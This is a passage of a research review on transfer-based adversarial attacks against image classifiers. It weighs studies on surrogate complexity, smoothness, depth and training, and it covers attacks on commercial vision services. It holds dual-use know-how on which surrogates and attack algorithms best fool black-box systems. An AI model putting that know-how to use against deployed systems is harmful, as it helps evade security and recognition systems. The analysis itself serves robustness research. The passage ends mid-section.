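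Ten surrogates are too few to support so strong a conclusion. With ten points, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate relationship. The range of surrogates was also narrow, since all of them were defended. If curvature levels off once adversarial training is strong enough, as Zhang and colleagues measured, these models would differ little in smoothness and the correlation would be weak. The experiment therefore does not show that adding robustness to a standard surrogate makes no difference.

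#### Defended and undefended surrogates

Fenaux and colleagues' attacks worked best when the surrogate matched the target in whether it was defended. On CIFAR-10, undefended targets misclassified 6% of unperturbed images. Attacks built on undefended surrogates raised this to 77% on average, while those built on defended surrogates raised it only to 21–28%. Defended targets misclassified 12% of unperturbed images, and attacks raised this to 15% with undefended surrogates and 19–21% with defended ones. The same pattern held on ImageNet.

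For an attacker who does not know whether the target is defended, the best surrogate depends on how likely a defense is. With one of the better attacks on ImageNet, an undefended surrogate produced 58% error on undefended targets and 30% on defended ones, while a defended surrogate produced 35% and 36%. The defended surrogate therefore gives a higher expected error only if the chance that the target is defended exceeds about 78%.

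Awad and colleagues found no such trade-off. They report the target's accuracy after the attack, so lower figures mean better transfer.

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of target, by 35 points against robust targets but only six against standard ones. Each figure is an average over 32 pairs of surrogate and target, on 2,000 images.

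The two studies agree that robust surrogates do better against robust targets. They disagree only about standard targets, and a likely reason is the difference in their attack budgets. On ImageNet, Awad and colleagues used four times the attack budget of Fenaux and colleagues, and larger attack budgets favour smoothness. Awad and colleagues' surrogates also had milder adversarial training. A change of 2/255 to every colour value of an ImageNet-sized image has a Euclidean length of about 3, which falls between the training budget of 1 that helped Zhang and colleagues' ImageNette surrogates and the training budget of 5 that often hurt them.

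On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 to every value has a length of about 1.7, which is larger than any budget Zhang and colleagues used in training. Defences strong enough for that benchmark would have lost a good deal of alignment with standard targets, so the poor results of these defences in the study by Fenaux and colleagues fit the same curve. This reconciliation is plausible but untested, because no single experiment varied the training budget, the attack budget and the type of target together.

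One of Fenaux and colleagues' results also suggests that defended surrogates can be too robust for attacks to transfer well. The LGV attack continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before using it. With the most robust surrogate on CIFAR-10, LGV produced 95% error against undefended targets, while the best of the other attacks reached 33%. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training removes much of the defence. If some of the smoothness remains, LGV may turn a very robust surrogate into a slightly robust one.

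Awad and colleagues explain their results by the features that the models learn. They used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, to compare an adversarially trained DenseNet121 with a standard one. On a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied on feather texture and background. Many models probably use features like the head, body and legs, so perturbations that disrupt them should transfer widely. This differs from the data-shift hypothesis, under which adversarial training moves the surrogate away from standard targets. Both could be true if adversarial training first removes quirks of the individual model and then, at larger budgets, also removes features that standard targets use. The attribution maps cover only a few examples and do not test this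 possibility.

### How much of the advice on simple surrogates survives

Smoothness could explain much of what Demontis and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues argue that a smoother loss has fewer and wider local maxima, so a smooth surrogate should also have low loss variance, which Demontis and colleagues linked to simplicity. For neural networks, a weight penalty could have improved transfer by making the surrogate smoother.

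The largest gains, however, came from linear surrogates, whose loss had no curvature at any regularisation strength. Strong regularisation must therefore have helped them only through alignment, not smoothness.

Alignment also explains the exception on Android malware, where a complex linear SVM was the better surrogate for a complex linear SVM target. An attacker who considered both smoothness and alignment would have chosen the right surrogate, provided they could measure alignment.

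The advice needs revision for deep networks, where regularisation methods differ in their effects. On CIFAR-10, strong Mixup reduced overfitting, narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy from 5.6 to 3.9 points, and raised test accuracy from 94.4% to 96.1%. Yet attacks crafted on the Mixup surrogate succeeded against ResNet50 less than half as often as those crafted on a surrogate with standard training. Input-gradient regularisation widened the accuracy gap to 7.2 points, but its attacks transferred far better. An attacker who chose the surrogate that overfitted least would therefore have picked one of the worst for transfer.

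Zhang and colleagues do not test the original advice directly, because their comparison of training methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette leaves out the weight penalty that Demontis and colleagues varied. The comparison shows that other regularisers can hurt transfer, but not that a moderate weight penalty would. Demontis and colleagues also claimed only that strongly regularised surrogates do better on average.

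The older advice to use simple surrogates is easier to follow, because a black-box attacker cannot measure alignment with the target. Zhang and colleagues suggest training surrogates in different ways, measuring alignment among them, and preferring a method that aligns well with all the others. They justify this with the triangle inequality for angles, which offers little assurance here. An alignment of 0.141 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, so an angle of more than about 8 degrees between two surrogates brings the total past 90 degrees, where the inequality no longer guarantees any alignment. Their experiments provide better support, since SAM did best in the comparison among their own surrogates and also raised alignment with every VGG16 target they tried, including those trained with Mixup, CutMix and adversarial examples.

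## The case that no rule about complexity holds in practice

Demontis and colleagues advise attackers to look for simple surrogates, and Zhang and colleagues recommend smooth, well-aligned ones. Both groups tested their advice mainly on targets they had trained themselves, on data much like the surrogate's. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Alibaba and Baidu, where the attacker knows neither the model nor its training data. They found no consistent benefit from a simpler surrogate and concluded that finding a good one takes trial and error.

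### The attacks on commercial services

Mao and colleagues tested two tasks. For object classification, they trained surrogates on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, with about 500 images per class. For gender classification, they used 10,000 photographs of faces, half of them men. They left Google out of the gender task because its service does not classify gender.

Most surrogates were ResNets, a family of deep image networks whose names give the number of layers. Mao and colleagues combined the following choices:

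- three depths (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50)
- training from scratch, or starting from weights already trained on all of ImageNet (pretraining)
- the original training data, the same data with random rotations and colour changes, or adversarial training
- nine attack algorithms

These make up 162 of the 180 settings in the full experiment. The other 18 used two more architectures, Inception V3 and VGG-16, with nine algorithms each. Mao and colleagues altered the same 200 test images in every setting, which gave 36,000 altered images per task.

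For most of the algorithms, the perturbation budget let each colour value change by up to a tenth of its range, or about 25 steps out of 255. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the noise is visible and call the experiment a stress test.

### Scoring a service that returns many labels

A commercial service returns a list of labels with confidence scores, and its labels differ from ImageNet's. For one photograph of a baseball, Amazon returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. This answer is not wrong, even though "Baseball" came third.

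Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand the labels that would count as correct for each class and service, choosing them from the service's responses to unaltered images. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon, and below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which attach low scores to many of their labels. An attack caused a misclassification if none of the remaining labels was on the list for the original class. It produced a match if one of them was on the list for the wrong class that the surrogate had chosen. One response can include labels for both classes, so an image can match without being misclassified.

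This method can understate an attack's success. "Sports" counts as correct for a baseball, so an attack that removes "Baseball" but leaves "Sports" counts as a failure. The method can also overstate success, because the misclassification rate includes images that the service would have got wrong without an attack.

Gender classification was simpler because Mao and colleagues counted the service's more confident answer as its prediction. They reported separate error rates for images of women and images of men.

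### Separating the factors

An attack's success rate depends on the service, the surrogate and the attack algorithm. Mao and colleagues separated the effects of these factors with a linear regression, which predicts each success rate by adding up a coefficient for each factor present. In one regression for object classification, targeting Google's service adds 0.235, using the fast gradient sign method adds 0.073, and using a pretrained surrogate subtracts 0.018, so the predicted misclassification rate for that combination is 29%.

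They added groups of factors in stages and recorded R², the share of the variation in success rates that the regression accounts for. If R² barely rises when a group is added, that group explains little that the earlier groups do not.

| Factors included | Objects misclassified | Objects matched | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service only | 0.645 | 0.382 | 0.150 | 0.352 |
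| Adding pretraining and training data | 0.656 | 0.430 | 0.218 | 0.395 |
| Adding the attack algorithm | 0.899 | 0.587 | 0.558 | 0.531 |
| Adding surrogate depth | 0.899 | 0.587 | 0.575 | 0.550 |
| Adding interactions | 0.902 | 0.594 | 0.600 | 0.575 |

The target service and the attack algorithm account for most of the variation that the regressions explain. Surrogate depth adds nothing measurable for object classification and about two percentage points for gender classification.

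### The effect of depth

The depth coefficients can be turned into average success rates over all services and algorithms:

| Surrogate | Objects misclassified | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13.9% | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 14.1% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.7% |

In object classification, the three depths did equally well. In gender classification, the shallowest network did best on both measures, as Mao and colleagues write. The figure for ResNet-34 on images of women rests on a coefficient of −0.009. If the coefficient were +0.009, ResNet-34 would be the best surrogate on that measure. The regression with interactions confirms the minus sign, since its terms for ResNet-34 come to about −0.01 when averaged over the training methods.

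The gender results therefore support the older advice more than the paper's summary suggests. Success rates were about a quarter lower with ResNet-50 as the surrogate than with ResNet-18. Gender classification has two classes, as do both of Demontis and colleagues' evasion tasks. Mao and colleagues suggest that the advice fails mainly on more complex tasks.

They ran two more experiments on objects. In the first, they used surrogates trained on the original data to attack their own VGG-16, which belongs to an older family of image networks also numbered by depth. Attacks from ResNet-34 transferred better than those from ResNet-18 (p = 0.028) or ResNet-50 (p = 0.035). These p-values come from a Wilcoxon test, which ranks paired differences, so they do not measure the size of the advantage.

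In the second, they attacked the four services with pretrained VGG surrogates of 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers. The misclassification rate was 0.06 percentage points higher with VGG-13 than with VGG-11, 7.8 points higher with VGG-16 and 0.03 points lower with VGG-19. Only the VGG-16 difference was significant.

Mao and colleagues conclude that a surrogate of suitable depth beats both shallower and deeper ones. The VGG results don't fit that conclusion well. If transfer rose gradually to a best depth and then fell, VGG-13 and VGG-19 should have done somewhat better than VGG-11, but all three performed almost identically. A peculiarity of the one VGG-16 network could produce this pattern. The best depth also differed between ResNets and VGGs and between the local target and the services, so an attacker could not have predicted it.

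Mao and colleagues doubt the advice to use simple surrogates because a surrogate can be too simple to do the task at all. The most complex surrogate in Demontis and colleagues' evasion experiments was a network with two hidden layers. Mao and colleagues found that such a network reached only about 15% accuracy on their object task, where guessing gives 10%. This is a good reason not to attack a modern image service with a tiny network. But it does not contradict the original advice, because Demontis and colleagues compared simple and complex settings of similar accuracy. Mao and colleagues changed the number of layers instead of the regularisation, and they describe their result as a complement to the earlier one.

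### What mattered more than depth

#### The service

Averaged over all settings, 23% of the altered objects fooled Google, 19% Baidu, 7% Amazon and 6% Alibaba. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures, because the label lists and confidence cut-offs differ. For the same reason, some of the variation that the regression attributes to the service may come from the scoring.

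An attacker usually cannot choose the target, so this factor is of little practical use. The figures also date from 2022 or earlier. Amazon's service keeps learning from new data, according to its documentation, so the same attacks might give different results on the current model.

#### The attack algorithm

Attackers do choose the algorithm, and this choice changed the misclassification rate on objects by up to 13 percentage points. Two methods that take a single step along the gradient did best, their multi-step versions did worse, and three methods that search for the smallest successful change did worst. Mao and colleagues suggest that the gradient at the original image is probably the information that transfers best, and that stronger attacks exploit too many details of the surrogate.

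The size of the perturbation may be a simpler explanation. Its Euclidean length had a correlation above 0.8 with the misclassification rate on every service. Single-step methods change nearly every pixel by the full amount allowed, while methods that search for small perturbations change the image much less.

Mao and colleagues tested this with an attack that uses no gradient. They raised or lowered each pixel value by 0.1 at random, and tried up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the surrogate. The table compares the results with the rate the regression gives for the fast gradient sign method, on a ResNet trained from scratch on the original data.

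| Service | Random changes that fooled the surrogate | Fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 39.1% | 31% |
| Baidu | 36.7% | 27% |
| Alibaba | 25.4% | 14% |
| Amazon | 16.5% | 15% |

The random changes did better on all four services, although the comparison is rough because the figures in the last column come from a regression and the surrogate had already screened the random patterns. If random noise works this well, the direction of a ResNet's gradient contributed little to the attacks, so the experiment is unlikely to show which surrogate has the better gradient. The equal performance of the three depths on objects is therefore weak evidence that depth would not matter with a smaller budget.

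#### Interactions between the surrogate's settings

Pretraining improved the surrogates' accuracy by about five percentage points. On gender, it raised both the matching rate and the misclassification rate. On objects, it raised the matching rate by two points but lowered the misclassification rate by about two. If pretraining made the surrogate more similar to the target, both rates should have risen, so Mao and colleagues argue that similarity between models is not a well-defined concept.

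Combining factors gave even less consistent results. Pretraining and data augmentation together lowered the misclassification rate on objects by more than their separate effects would predict, but had the opposite effect on images of men. Mao and colleagues call these interactions chaotic and specific to the task.

Small samples could explain much of this. The regressions had 486 or 648 observations, but these came from only 18 ResNet surrogates per task, each reused for every algorithm and service. The regression with interactions has 13 coefficients to describe the differences among those 18 networks, so it can come close to fitting the peculiarities of each one. The p-values are also too low because they were calculated as if the observations were independent.

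How the surrogate is trained can also matter more than these results suggest. Adversarial training changed Mao and colleagues' success rates by two points or less, but they tried only one recipe. The light adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues used often helped much more against commercial services.

### Architecture family

If complexity is a poor guide, an attacker might instead choose a surrogate by its network family. Su, Zhang and colleagues compared 18 image classifiers in 2018 and found that attacks built on VGG networks transferred to every kind of target, while attacks built on other networks almost never transferred outside the surrogate's own family.

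Mao and colleagues compared VGG-16, ResNet-18 and Inception V3 on the commercial services and found no dominant family. Their results contradict the claim that surrogates other than VGG almost never work, but they are less clear about VGG itself. The VGG regression implies that VGG-16 caused an average misclassification rate of about 22% over the nine algorithms, compared with about 13% for the pretrained ResNets on the same data, though VGG-16 may have done worse than the others with particular algorithms. VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19 averaged only about 14%, so the advantage was specific to VGG-16.

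### Random starting weights

Two surrogates with the same depth, architecture and training data can give different transfer results. Training starts from random weights, which influence the decision boundary where the data don't determine it.

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, measured this effect with 102 VGG-19 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images. The networks differed only in their starting weights. Two served as surrogates and 100 as targets. Katzir and Elovici used the same attack settings on both surrogates, making 100 altered versions of each of 100 images with each one. They checked whether corresponding images from the two surrogates had the same outcome on each target.

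The outcomes agreed 80% of the time, but many of the altered images fooled no target, whichever surrogate produced them. Agreement fell to 27% without those images, and to 14% when the target also had to make the same mistake as the surrogate.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker cannot predict whether a particular altered image will work, even with full knowledge of the target's training data and architecture. Their example is a person trying to get past face recognition at an airport. An attack that works 80% of the time would be useless to someone who cannot risk being caught.

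A rule about complexity concerns the average over many images, so this does not refute it. An attacker who can try hundreds of images cares about that average, which varies less than the outcome for any one image. The attack in this study also produced images very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, and attacks that use up a fixed budget would probably agree more often.

The choice of original image mattered more than the choice of perturbation. In a similar experiment on digits, success rates for different perturbations of the same image had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all images. Mao and colleagues also found that the original image mattered on the commercial services, where images that the surrogate already misclassified made better starting points. The kind of target made a large difference too. The same altered digits fooled an average of 8% of neural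 networks and 74% of random forests, and the success rates of individual images against the two kinds of target had a correlation of only 0.24.

Random starting weights also weaken the evidence on depth. Mao and colleagues do not describe training several networks per setting, so VGG-16's lead, or ResNet-34's lead against the local target, could be due to chance. Demontis and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues repeated their runs, so their comparisons are more reliable on this point.

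### Newer attacks on the same surrogate

A recent benchmark shows how much the attack algorithm can matter when the surrogate's architecture stays fixed. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. Most attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and could change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255. The targets included ViT, a vision transformer, and VGG-16, a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels layer by layer.

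| Attack from ResNet-50 | Success on VGG-16 | Success on ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| The same method in ten small steps | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| MEF, which looks for a wide region of high loss | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| DRA, which first fine-tunes the surrogate | 96.8% | 75.3% |
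| OPS, which averages over many altered inputs | 98.8% | 90.6% |

The plain multi-step attack did worse than the single-step attack, as it did on the commercial services. But multi-step attacks with better optimisation did far better than both, so Mao and colleagues' preference for single steps applies only to the older algorithms they tested. DRA's result shows that retraining a surrogate can greatly improve transfer without changing its number of layers.

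The benchmark does not compare surrogates of different depths, so it cannot show whether a simpler surrogate would help these newer attacks. It does show that the gain from switching attack algorithms can be far larger than the differences Mao and colleagues measured between surrogate depths.

### How the test protocol changes the result

The way researchers run the test can also produce high success rates. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that the usual protocol, which allows changes of up to 16/255 and counts any error as a success, overstates transfer. A large enough change may damage the image so much that many models fail, even if they share no particular weakness.

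One study tested seven attacks from a standard ResNet-50 against three other architectures, using only images that every model classified correctly before the attack. The strongest attack, OPS, succeeded 71.9% of the time at a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255. When it had to produce a chosen wrong label, those rates fell to 11.7% and 0.3%. OPS fooled the surrogate itself at least 95% of the time in all these tests, so the attack was still working.

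The fall from 71.9% to 14.3% does not by itself prove that distortion caused the earlier success, because a smaller budget weakens every transferred attack, even one whose direction suits the target perfectly. Noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation would be a better control. The random changes that Mao and colleagues tested come close to this, and the success of those changes supports the concern about distortion, at least at their larger budget.

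Measured success rates also depend on whether the test includes images that the target already misclassifies. In the benchmark, every gradient-based attack succeeded between 40% and 50% of the time against one adversarially trained model, while the same attacks ranged from 7.5% to 68.4% against ViT. This is probably because the adversarially trained model misclassifies many unaltered images, and the benchmark counts those errors as successes.

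Under the permissive protocol, a standard multi-step attack from the ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 6.2% of the time on average at 16/255. The same attack from an adversarially trained Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, succeeded 78.5% of the time against undefended targets. The two surrogates differ in both architecture and training, so the comparison cannot show which helped, although the gain fits the smoothness account.

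Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tested transfer between two ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. With perturbations of up to 4/255, attacks from the standard network fooled the adversarially trained one at most 2.2% of the time, and attacks in the opposite direction succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. Matching a target's architecture and depth therefore does not guarantee transfer.

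### Testing against a range of surrogates

If no rule identifies the best surrogate, an evaluator could test a system's vulnerability with several different ones. Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose a way to choose them in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*. They argue that testing every possible attack is infeasible because the input space is too large and each surrogate may expose different weaknesses.

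Cox and Bunzel's method uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. The tester selects more than two surrogates, ideally five or more, including at least one that is very similar to the system and at least one that is very different. They suggest a score of about 0.55 or higher for similar networks and 0.35 or lower for different ones. They would then use a regression to estimate the overall risk from the results.

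Including dissimilar surrogates makes sense if similarity does not reliably predict transfer. For example, Mao and colleagues' pretrained surrogates caused more matches but fewer misclassifications, and a single similarity score could not predict both. The method is also easier for a defender to use than for an attacker, because calculating CKA requires access to the target's internal activations.

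Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, so it is unknown whether their selection finds more successful attacks than the same number of surrogates chosen at random. Testers may also find few networks that meet the thresholds, because most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, with a median of about 0.45, and both thresholds lie near the ends of that range. The proposal sets no rule for the surrogates' complexity. Cox and Bunzel would like the number of surrogates to depend on the complexity of the system under test, but they say this complexity is currently difficult to quantify.

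## Whether the studies mean the same thing by complexity

The studies disagree partly because they mean different things by "complexity". Demontis and colleagues made surrogates simpler by strengthening a penalty, and Mao and colleagues did it by removing layers. Other researchers have stopped training early or smoothed the network's units. These methods all make a model simpler in some sense, but they affect its accuracy, smoothness and gradient alignment differently.

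### Penalties and layers

For Demontis and colleagues, complexity depends on a learning algorithm's settings, so they compare it only between models trained with the same algorithm. They wouldn't compare the complexity of a linear SVM with that of a neural network, for example. They mention the number of neurons as one such setting, but their surrogates differed only in the strength of the penalty.

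Mao and colleagues measure complexity by counting layers and parameters. They argue that changing the depth within one family of networks is a better test for realistic targets than changing the regularisation. Demontis and colleagues use the variability of the loss and the size of the input gradient as metrics that tend to fall as complexity falls, but Mao and colleagues describe these metrics as Demontis and colleagues' definition of complexity. Mao and colleagues left out the variability of the loss because measuring it requires retraining the surrogate on many samples, which takes too much computation for large networks. They therefore tested the advice to use simple surrogates with a different kind of simplicity, and did not test the explanation behind that advice.

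Layers and parameters can also rank two networks differently. DenseNet-121 has far more layers than ResNet-18 but fewer parameters.

### Network capacity

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used the number of parameters as a rough measure of capacity. They attacked a VGG-19 network using many published ImageNet networks as surrogates, leaving out VGG networks because of their similarity to the target. The best surrogates had a low test error and few parameters, while those with a high error or many parameters did much worse.

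Their results for two ResNets allow a comparison within one model family. The table gives success rates at a perturbation budget of 15/255, first for a single-step attack and then for a five-step one.

| Target | ResNet-18 surrogate | ResNet-101 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 51.8% / 58.0% | 38.9% / 41.6% |
| VGG-16 | 45.1% / 51.7% | 33.1% / 40.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 41.1% / 49.2% | 33.2% / 46.9% |
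| DenseNet-161 | 30.0% / 35.8% | 28.7% / 43.2% |

The shallower network did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Depth made little difference in the DenseNet family, where DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 were within three points of each other against both VGG targets.

Wu and colleagues then varied only depth on MNIST, using networks with 500 units in each hidden layer. Single-step attacks from a network with no hidden layers fooled the others 63% of the time on average, compared with 50% for attacks from a network with two hidden layers, 45% with four and 30% with eight. They reported that all these networks fitted the training set perfectly. But a network with no hidden layers is a linear classifier, and Szegedy and colleagues' linear digit classifier had at least 6.7% training error, so the best surrogate was probably also the least accurate.

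On CIFAR-10, attacks from deeper surrogates again tended to transfer worse, except those from ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 on ResNet-20. Wu and colleagues advise against deep surrogates but say they do not fully understand why these transfer worse.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) also reports that transfer falls as capacity grows. However, its experiment used adversarially trained networks and varied the capacity of the surrogate and target together, so both were wide or both were simple. A wide target may be harder to attack, so the result does not show whether a wide or simple surrogate is better.

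### Undertrained surrogates

An attacker can also limit complexity by using a network from partway through its training. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) call a surrogate undertrained if it has had fewer training steps and a higher validation loss than the fully trained version, which is the one with the lowest validation loss.

They trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, and saved each network after every epoch. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, dropped to a tenth of its value at epochs 30 and 60. They attacked separately trained networks of the same five kinds, changing each colour value by at most 0.05 of its range, or about 13/255. The next table gives the accuracy of these target networks after a multi-step attack with momentum from a ResNet-18 surrogate,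 so lower figures mean better transfer.

| Target | Fully trained surrogate | Undertrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| SENet18 | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 26.6% | 5.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.9% | 2.2% |

The comparison somewhat favours undertraining, because Miller and Vosoughi picked the best of about 45 saved versions after seeing the results and compared it with a single fully trained one. But for all but one of the attacks, the same epoch was best against every target, so an attacker could find that epoch by testing on their own networks.

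The gains from undertraining were smaller on ImageNet. Attacks from an undertrained DenseNet121 cut ResNet18's accuracy to 5.3%, compared with 17.1% for attacks from a fully trained DenseNet121. Undertraining a MobileNetV2 surrogate made its attacks slightly weaker against three of the five targets.

Miller and Vosoughi measured gradient alignment and loss curvature at each epoch. Alignment with the targets rose sharply after epoch 30, when transfer improved, but often stayed high after transfer began to decline. Curvature dipped around the best epoch for every network except MobileNetV2, which gained least. For all five networks, curvature was lower at the best epoch than at the end of training. A regression on alignment, curvature and the kind of surrogate explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy.

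They also checked whether curvature reflects the local maxima that can trap an attack. Momentum helps an attack escape such maxima, so it should help more on surrogates with higher curvature. The benefit of momentum did correlate with curvature, at 0.86 on average.

Undertraining helped less with Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate learning rate for each weight, and did not help when both the surrogate and the target had gone through effective adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training already lowers curvature, so stopping early may add little.

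### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to fit its data with simple functions. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied it in CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. They argue that output sensitivity, a common measure of complexity, makes a simple model with large outputs look complex. For example, 5x is five times as sensitive as x, but both are straight lines.

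Their own measure is the ratio of a model's sensitivity to coarse patterns in an image to its sensitivity to fine detail, so a higher ratio means a stronger simplicity bias. To change the bias, they replaced the network's ReLU units with a version that has a parameter β. At β = 1 the unit is an ordinary ReLU, and lower values make it smoother. After they fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.59 at β = 1 and 2.39 at β = 0.7.

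The transfer test used a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101, each as the surrogate for the other, and varied only the surrogate's β. The multi-step attack could change each colour value by up to 0.03 of its range, about 8/255. The table also gives the surrogate's own accuracy under the same kind of attack.

| β | ResNet-50 surrogate's accuracy | ResNet-101 target's accuracy | ResNet-101 surrogate's accuracy | ResNet-50 target's accuracy |
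|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 41.2% | 55.3% | 33.9% | 53.9% |
| 0.9 | 40.7% | 54.8% | 35.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.8 | 28.1% | 54.4% | 22.4% | 53.0% |
| 0.7 | 26.6% | 53.5% | 22.7% | 52.8% |

The strongest bias, at β = 0.7, gave the best transfer in both directions, but it lowered the target's accuracy by less than two points. With 5,000 images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Only the ResNet-101 surrogate at β = 0.9 transferred worse than the unmodified version. Chang and colleagues suggest that the surrogate's greater robustness at this setting hurt transfer.

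The table supports that suggestion, because the targets' accuracy closely follows the surrogate's. The attack also fooled the surrogate more often at β = 0.7, so more of its images had a chance of transferring, which may be a simpler explanation for the overall gain. The experiment therefore does not show that simpler features transfer better.

### What each change does to the surrogate

The four ways of simplifying a surrogate have different effects, and for most of them, nobody has measured all the relevant properties. The table omits the other training methods that Zhang and colleagues compared.

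| Change | Accuracy | Smoothness | Alignment with targets | Loss variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty (Demontis and colleagues) | Similar, by design | Linear models have no curvature at any setting | Higher on average for evasion | Lower |
| Fewer layers (Wu and colleagues, Mao and colleagues) | Often lower, and very low if the network is too small | Not compared across depths | Not compared across depths | Not measured |
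| Shorter training (Miller and Vosoughi) | Higher validation loss | Better at the best epoch than at the end of training | Rises sharply, then often stays high | Not measured |
| Smoother units (Chang and colleagues) | Slightly higher | Less sensitive to fine detail | Not measured | Not measured |

Wu and colleagues use "variance" differently from Demontis and colleagues, who measure differences between networks trained on different samples. Wu's "variance-reduced" attack averages the surrogate's gradient over noisy copies of an image, which evens out differences between neighbouring inputs for one fixed network. A network's loss can be smooth and still change a great deal on retraining, so low variance in Wu's sense does not imply low variance in Demontis's.

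### Which results conflict

The results of Demontis and colleagues and of Mao and colleagues conflict only if the advice about penalties is extended to all forms of complexity. It would then predict that ResNet-18 is the best surrogate of the three ResNets for attacking the cloud services, which was true for gender classification but not for object classification.

The disagreement between Wu and colleagues and Mao and colleagues is real, because both varied the depth of ResNets on ImageNet photographs. In Wu and colleagues' tests, adversarial examples made on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-13 more often than those made on ResNet-101, by about 13 points with the single-step attack and 16 with the five-step one. Mao and colleagues found no difference between 18, 34 and 50 layers on the services, and ResNet-34 did best against their own VGG-16. Mao and colleagues used a larger perturbation budget, at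 which random noise also worked well. This could have hidden an advantage for ResNet-18, but would not explain why ResNet-34 did better. Wu and colleagues used one published network per depth, so part of the disagreement could come from chance differences between individual networks.

The studies' findings about targets also seem to conflict, but they are compatible. Demontis and colleagues found simple targets harder to attack, while *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* found less transfer between wide networks. The regularization penalty that makes a target simpler also shrinks its input gradient, and extra width gives adversarial training more capacity to fit perturbed images.

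Chang and colleagues' white-box results are harder to reconcile with the others. Their smoother networks, which were not adversarially trained, were easier to attack, possibly because the attack worked poorly on the ordinary networks. It left the unmodified ResNet-50 with 41% accuracy, while Miller and Vosoughi's transferred attacks left undefended networks with as little as 2%, though with a larger budget. A rough loss can stop a gradient attack early, so smoothing the units may have improved the attack without making the network more vulnerable.

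### Too simple or too variable

A surrogate can fail because it is too simple to learn the task, like Mao and colleagues' network with two hidden layers, which classified objects barely better than guessing. It can also fail because it depends too much on its training sample, as the complex linear SVMs in the digit experiment did even though they were accurate.

Suppose the surrogate's gradient has three parts at right angles to one another. One part has length 1 and points in the direction that harms the target. Another has length b and comes from what the surrogate is too simple to learn, so it stays the same on retraining. The third has length c and comes from the particular training sample, so it changes on retraining. Then:

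alignment with the useful direction = 1 / √(1 + b² + c²)

alignment between two retrained copies = (1 + b²) / (1 + b² + c²)

As complexity grows, b should shrink and c should grow. These invented values show the effect:

| Surrogate | b | c | Alignment with the useful direction | Alignment between retrained copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far too simple | 3 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Simple | 1 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
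| Intermediate | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Complex | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Very complex | 0 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The intermediate surrogate is best. The values in the last row match the 0.37 and 0.14 for complex linear SVMs on digits. The surrogate that is far too simple hardly changes when retrained, so an attacker who looked only for stability or low loss variance would choose the worst surrogate in the table. Demontis and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing settings with similar accuracy, which keeps b small.

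Several results fit this picture. Wu and colleagues' best ImageNet surrogates had low test error, which suggests a small b, and few parameters, which suggests a small c. When Miller and Vosoughi attacked one ResNet18 with another, surrogates from epochs 20 to 40 transferred better than earlier or later ones. The best level of complexity should also depend on the task, since a model too simple for photographs of objects may be adequate for digits. This would explain why a network with no hidden layers could be the best surrogate on MNIST. Mao and colleagues' VGG results fit less well, because only VGG-16 stood out and its neighbours in depth did no better than the shallowest network.

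### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies measured how the loss variance of large networks changes as they become simpler. An experiment on CIFAR-10 could do this at a reasonable cost:

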